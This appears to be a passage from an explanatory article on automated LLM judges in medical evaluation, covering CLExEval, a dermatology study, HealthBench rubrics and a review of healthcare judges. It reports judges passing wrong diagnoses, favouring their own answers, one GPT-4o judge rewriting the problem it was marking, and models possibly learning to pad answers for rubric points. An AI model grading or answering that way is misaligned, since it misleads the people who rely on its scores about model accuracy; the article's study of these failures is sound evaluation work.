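*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) used five versions of each of 40 published reports of rare cases. The first was the full report. The second left out the name of the diagnosis, the third also left out the strongest clue, and the fourth left out the two strongest. For the fifth, clinicians removed or blurred most of what pointed to the disease. Two language models diagnosed every version. They were GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small open model trained for medicine.

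Two licensed physicians and two senior interns scored the 400 answers on seven dimensions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The dimensions included diagnostic precision (whether the final diagnosis was right and specific) and communication (whether the answer was clear and well organised). Two people scored each answer, for a total of 5,600 scores.

Removing clues lowered GPT-4o-mini's diagnostic precision much more than its communication score. With the fewest clues, it averaged 0.881 for communication and 0.453 for diagnostic precision, a gap of 0.428. Across all five versions, it averaged 0.938 and 0.713, a gap of 0.225.

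Some of that gap comes from the design. No doctor tried to diagnose the stripped cases, so nobody knows how often they still contained enough information for a correct diagnosis. When they don't, the best answer is that several diseases remain possible. Both models were prompted to state their uncertainties, but the communication score covered clarity, structure and professional presentation, so a badly overconfident answer could still score well.

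The researchers had also prompted GPT-4o-mini to write polished explanations. They told it to act as a senior diagnostician and write a "rich, educational" narrative, and gave it an example answer that uses the words "I'm confident" when it reaches a diagnosis. HuatuoGPT received no such instructions, so its lower communication score (0.777) is partly a result of the prompts.

Ajmal M. and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.482 between communication and diagnostic precision, and conclude that good language is an unreliable guide to medical correctness. The correlation would be 1 if sorting the answers by communication put them in the same order as sorting them by precision, and 0 if the two orders were unrelated. At 0.482, the ranking on one accounts for about 23% of the variation in the ranking on the other (0.482 squared). A reader who trusted the clearer answers would do better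 than chance but would still accept many wrong diagnoses.

Even this correlation may overstate the link between clear writing and a correct diagnosis, because the same people scored both, and someone who knows that a diagnosis is wrong may also find the answer less clear. The stronger correlation (0.692) between precision and the depth of the justification is open to the same doubt, since the reasons for a wrong diagnosis probably look shallower to a rater who knows the right one.

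### Which failures the judges passed

Ajmal M. and colleagues then collected 142 failures, which experts had scored 0.25 or lower, and gave them to four automated judges. Each judge received the case, the scoring guide, the model's complete answer with its reasoning, and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or higher counted as a pass, so to pass one of these failures, a judge had to score it at least two steps higher than the experts had.

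| Judge | Failures with a usable score | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 142 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 100% |

One printed case shows that an automated judge can fail badly even when it is given the correct diagnosis. A five-day-old boy had been vomiting since birth, with no bile in the vomit, and had not passed his first stool. He had pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT diagnosed duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along, in the first part of the intestine. The experts gave the diagnosis 0 and the automated judges gave it 1.

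HuatuoGPT's explanation also contradicts itself. It first places the blockage above the point where bile enters the intestine, because the vomit contained no bile, but later places it in the third portion of the duodenum, which is below that point. A careful judge could have caught this contradiction without knowing the correct diagnosis. But the two conditions are similar, so a judge might also have accepted the answer as close enough.

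GPT-4o-mini passed about half of the 142 failures, which came from all seven dimensions and not only from diagnosis. A partial breakdown in an appendix shows that it passed only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the failures in differential reasoning, the weighing of alternative diagnoses.

If each failure counts under only one dimension, the published percentages fit 33 failures of differential reasoning and either 58 or 84 wrong diagnoses. GPT-4o-mini would then have passed 9 of the 58 wrong diagnoses or 13 of the 84. The rest of its 68 passes (59 or 55) would have been for answers that the experts had failed for other reasons.

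Ajmal M. and colleagues attribute the 97.0% to the effect of fluent reasoning on the judge, but correct diagnoses could also explain it. The experts scored HuatuoGPT lower than GPT-4o-mini for differential reasoning (0.552 against 0.876) because HuatuoGPT often settled early on one disease. Most of the 33 failures were therefore probably HuatuoGPT's, and in some of them that disease may have been the right one. When the diagnosis matched the reference, the judge may have given high marks for everything else too.

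The communication failures fit the fluency explanation even less well. The DeepSeek judge passed all of them, although these answers were in the set because experts thought they communicated badly. The judge therefore overlooked poor writing, whereas Ajmal M. and colleagues take the result as a sign that judges have difficulty penalising fluent presentation.

A judge may also have passed wrong diagnoses because it found the reference diagnosis in the reasoning and missed that the model had rejected it. The correct disease appeared in the reasoning before the model settled on another in 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's 86 wrong diagnoses and 44% of HuatuoGPT's 100. Showing the judge only the final answer would test this explanation.

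The two most lenient judges, Llama and HuatuoGPT, are not fit to judge diagnoses. Llama passed 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses even though it had the right ones, and HuatuoGPT passed every failure for which it returned a usable score. But the set held only failures, so these two may pass everything, whether well or badly written. Three of the judges were also very small models, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the judges developers would choose now.

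Relying on two senior interns, each with four and a half years of medical education, is a smaller concern. The raters' scores agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.802, where 1 is perfect), but two people can share a mistake about a rare disease. The abstract's phrase "expert-physician annotations" also overstates the panel's experience.

### Whether medical judges favour their own answers

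HuatuoGPT and GPT-4o-mini also scored their own answers. Ajmal M. and colleagues measured self-preference as the score a model gave itself minus the average score its answers got from the other judges. Self-preference was 0.096 for HuatuoGPT and 0.051 for GPT-4o-mini. The table also lists the experts' averages for comparison, assuming that all three columns cover the same answers and dimensions.

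| Answers written by | Experts | Other judges | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.867 | 0.856 | 0.907 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 0.699 | 0.786 | 0.882 |

This measure cannot distinguish favouritism from general leniency. If a judge scores every answer 0.1 higher than other judges do, it will seem to favour its own answers by 0.1. HuatuoGPT passed every failing answer it scored, so leniency could explain its whole result. A better test would check whether a judge's scores exceed other judges' scores by more on its own answers than on other models' answers.

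The other judges scored HuatuoGPT's answers 0.087 higher than the experts did, and GPT-4o-mini's answers slightly lower. If polished writing had driven their scores, they should have overrated GPT-4o-mini, because the experts thought it communicated better. Judges that score most answers near 0.8 would produce this pattern however well the answers were written.

A judge may also approve a mistake because it shares the writer's blind spots, as could have happened with the traffic light. Hiding the writer's identity from the judge would not help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* that this problem can affect any two models from the same family.

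### A judge that matched dermatologists

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, an evaluation of skin diagnoses at Yale. They asked five models for the three most likely diagnoses for photographs from public collections and hospital patients. GPT-4o judged whether any of the three matched the reference diagnosis. To check its judgments, dermatologists assessed some of the same answers from four of the models.

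The researchers summarised the agreement with F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of answers the judge accepted that dermatologists also accepted. Recall is the share of answers dermatologists accepted that the judge also accepted. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the hospital patients, precision was 0.944, recall was 0.810 and F1 was 0.872. For the public photographs, precision was 0.950, recall was 0.826 and F1 was 0.884.

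F1 ignores the wrong answers that the judge correctly rejected, which matter most here, but these counts can be reconstructed from the published tables. The tables are consistent with around 240 answers about hospital patients, of which dermatologists accepted 42. The judge accepted 34 of those 42 and only 2 of the roughly 200 wrong ones. For the public photographs, it accepted 19 of 23 correct answers and 1 of 97 wrong ones.

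The judge's false acceptance rate was therefore about 1%, and it accepted 81% of correct answers. It discriminated well, with a d′ of about 3.2 for the hospital patients, compared with an average of only about 0.5 for JUPE's judges, which had no reference answer. It was also strict, with an acceptance threshold of about +0.7, partly because it could credit only the first three diagnoses in an answer, while dermatologists could credit any of them.

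GPT-4o did this in two requests. In the first, it extracted the disease names from the answer and ignored the descriptions. In the second, it compared only those names with the reference and replied yes or no to each, so good writing could not affect the match.

Comparing the two studies can't show whether removing the prose made the difference, because they also differed in other ways. Ajmal M. and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini was given the whole answer and passed 15.5% of wrong diagnoses, but GPT-4o is a larger model, the diseases were different, and one team counted matches while the other used a graded scale. A direct test would give one judge the same diagnoses and reference answers twice, once with the explanations and once without. In the meantime, extracting the diagnosis first takes little effort and removes one possible source of error.

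### True statements in wrong answers

The dermatologists also rated the answers from 1 to 5 for specificity and for factuality, which meant the accuracy of everything other than the diagnosis. Specificity ratings separated right answers from wrong ones much better than factuality ratings did. The table gives the averages for MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google.

| | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
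|---|---|---|
| Factuality, public photographs | 4.73 | 4.16 |
| Factuality, hospital photographs | 4.50 | 3.36 |
| Specificity, public photographs | 4.18 | 2.21 |
| Specificity, hospital photographs | 4.25 | 1.23 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models err mainly because they fail to pick out the telling features of a photograph, and less because they reason badly. The way specificity was scored weakens that conclusion. Dermatologists could see the reference diagnosis and scored whether an answer stressed features relevant to it. An answer that argued in precise detail for the wrong disease would therefore score low. This means the measure separates right answers from wrong ones partly by definition, and a clinician who doesn't yet know the diagnosis cannot use it.

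The factuality ratings are more useful, although each average for right answers is based on at most 11 answers. Another medical model, LLaVA-Med, scored 4.00 for factuality on the hospital photographs whether its diagnosis was right or wrong. A judge that checks statements one by one would find few errors in many of these answers, as it would in the paragraph about the clot.

### Tasks that judges do well and badly

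Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies of automated judges in healthcare, published between January 2023 and February 2026. In the 13 studies from which they took agreement rates, judges agreed with human experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%.

Raw agreement can look high by luck. If physicians and a judge each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

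κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In one study, the judge agreed with experts 80% of the time but kappa was only 0.59, which implies that chance would have produced about 51% agreement. Across ten studies, the median kappa was 0.78.

The results vary a lot by task. These examples come from the review.

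| Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking statements in hospital summaries one at a time | Agreement | 0.89 |
| Scoring information gathering in a simulated clinical examination | Correlation | 0.92 |
| Rating mental-health counselling replies | Agreement | 0.73 |
| Scoring the safety of counselling replies | Correlation | 0.48 |
| Sorting links between biomedical terms into four types | Agreement | 0.66 |

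Li and colleagues conclude that judges do better on narrow tasks with explicit scoring rules than on open-ended ones. Jiang and colleagues' result fits this pattern, since matching a stated diagnosis to a reference is a narrow task. But there are exceptions, such as another judge whose scores for psychological safety correlated at 0.94 with experts'. The studies also used different judges and experts, so the task may not be the only reason their results differ. Li and colleagues know of no large experiment that varied the judge's design while keeping the clinical task fixed.

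The review reports two findings about invented facts that seem to conflict. In one study, judges did well at checking statements in hospital summaries, with 89% agreement over 13,290 statements. In another, they were unreliable at detecting invented facts in summaries of clinical documents. The procedure may explain the difference. In the first study, software split the text into single statements and the judge compared each with the patient's records. A judge that scores a whole summary has to identify which statements need checking, and a smoothly written paragraph gives few cues.

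Automated judges can also introduce errors of their own. In a test on clinical trial design, a judge based on GPT-4o altered the matching problem it was supposed to mark and then solved the altered version. In studies of diagnostic coding, judges confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones, which made the models look more accurate than they were.

Li and colleagues say that judges may reward fluency despite factual errors, mistake clear organisation for completeness, and treat an assertive tone as a sign of credibility. This warning, based on three of the 134 studies, is the closest their review comes to addressing the effect of good writing. It is reasonable, but the review does not estimate how often these mistakes happen or how much they change a score.

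Physicians are an imperfect standard too. In one study, the automated judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%. Reporting only the first figure makes the judge look much better. When experts disagree this much, it is unclear which verdict a perfect judge would give.

### Grading against a physician's list

Another approach is to replace one broad question, such as whether an answer is good, with many small ones. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, does this for 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own list of criteria, called a rubric. According to *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, 262 clinicians with experience across 60 countries wrote the criteria.

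Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An answer earns 7 points if it says that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total it could have earned.

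The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of the same kind, the grader receives the clinical context, the answer and a single criterion, and returns true or false with a short reason.

A hypothetical rubric for the man with the torn aorta shows how this could limit the reward for style. The example compares the tidy paragraph about the clot with a clumsily written note that suggests a tear.

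| Criterion | Points | Tidy paragraph | Clumsy note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the possibility of a torn aorta | +10 | No | Yes |
| Recommends an urgent scan of the aorta | +8 | No | Yes |
| Recognises the heart attack pattern | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the reasoning clearly | +3 | Yes | No |
| Recommends anti-clotting drugs before ruling out a tear | −10 | Yes | No |

The tidy paragraph scores −3 out of 25, or −12%, and the clumsy note scores 22, or 88%. Clear writing earns 3 points, which cannot make up for the missing diagnosis. But the rubric works only because a physician who knew about the tear wrote it, so it is a more detailed reference answer.

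Agnoli and colleagues checked the grader by repeating OpenAI's comparison on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for criteria that an answer met and criteria it did not meet. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

The physicians did not agree with each other very well, and the grader therefore agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. But the grader's errors may do more harm. Differences between strict and lenient physicians tend to cancel out over thousands of criteria. If GPT-4.1 accepts a criterion more readily when the answer is well written, the resulting errors all favour models that write well, so they never cancel out. A single agreement score doesn't show which kind of error a grader makes.

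Agnoli and colleagues' results show that polished text can score badly on a rubric. They graded Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Gemini writes above search results, on more than 3,400 HealthBench questions. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. When the rubric listed a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews made it. But the study had no badly written versions for comparison, so it can't show whether good writing earned extra points.

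Rubrics can reward length more directly. About 70% of the criteria in Agnoli and colleagues' study described something a good answer should include, so a longer answer had more chances to earn points. That may be fair if the extra content helps the patient, but a model can also learn to mention everything, whether or not it helps.

Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) addressed this in HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians' work. It deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so an answer of 4,000 characters loses nearly 6 points. The penalty discourages padding but does not adjust for tone or fluency.

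HealthBench Professional also replaced the grader with GPT-5.4. A version of ChatGPT for clinicians that runs on GPT-5.4 scored highest, ahead of physicians who had unlimited time and web access. The grader and the top-scoring system therefore used the same underlying model, which again raises the problem of shared blind spots. Physician-written criteria leave the grader less room for bias towards its own model's answers than an overall score does, but it must still judge whether a vague sentence meets a criterion. Grading the same answers with another company's model would show whether the ranking depends on this overlap.

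### Rubrics with weaker graders

An automated judge may fail to apply the rubric it is given. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took one criterion from each of 500 HealthBench conversations and had a small model write one answer that met it and one that violated it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then judged whether each answer met the criterion. It got both verdicts right in only 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs. Random guessing would have got both right in 25%.

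Some of the answers may not have met or violated the criteria as intended, because a small model wrote them, although the researchers checked the pairs for quality. Even so, the result is poor enough to rule out Qwen2.5-7B as a rubric grader. The result does not apply to GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.4, which the researchers did not test.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a program to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria, without the answers, and it did better than chance. They see this as a sign that the wording of a rubric biases the judge. But the program could also beat chance at predicting a perfect judge's verdicts, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Most answers advise seeing a doctor if symptoms get worse, and few ask which country the patient lives in, so many of the verdicts are predictable from the criteria.

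Newer judges do better, but some researchers still give certain tasks to people instead. In *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark of medical information in two languages, GPT-5.4 mini scored qualities such as completeness against a checklist. On 230 answers that people also scored, its score matched theirs exactly 73% to 83% of the time on the three harder dimensions and was almost never more than one step away. The researchers left factual accuracy to annotators with medical training.

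### An accurate judge and a misleading score

Ajmal M. and colleagues use the phrase "evaluation illusion" for fluent answers that hide wrong diagnoses. They took it from Agrawal, Chen and colleagues (2025), whose paper has a broader argument. *The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine* argues that tests of medical models often fail to show how well the models would work in practice, because of the data, tasks and metrics that researchers choose. It calls for evaluations that reflect the setting where people will use the model, and for researchers to report their methods openly.

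On this view, a score can mislead even if the judge makes no mistakes. Jiang and colleagues' results are a good example of the problem with data. GPT-4.1 included the right diagnosis among its three for 32% to 49% of the public photographs, but only 25% of the hospital ones. The judge agreed with dermatologists about equally well on both, so a change in the judge's accuracy probably doesn't explain the fall. The hospital patients had more serious diseases, and their photographs varied more in lighting and framing. A hospital that relied on the public score would expect too much of the model.

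Accuracy also depends on the task. When GPT-4.1 received the referring doctor's note along with the photographs, its accuracy on the hospital cases rose to 39%. In some notes the doctor suggested a diagnosis, and in others the doctor only described the patient. From the photographs alone, the model was right about 23% of the time in both groups. With the notes, it was right 47% of the time when the doctor had suggested a diagnosis and 32% when they had not. Some of the extra correct answers may repeat the doctor's suggestion, and a judge that matches names will score those the same as diagnoses the model reached on its own.

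Ajmal M. and colleagues' 47.9% is the share of failures of various kinds that a judge passed, while Jiang and colleagues' F1 of 0.87 measures agreement on the names of diseases, so comparing the two figures directly can mislead. On wrong diagnoses alone, the false acceptance rate was 15.5% in the first study and about 1% in the second. That difference is still large, but neither rate shows how often a judge would catch a wrong diagnosis without the right one to compare it with.
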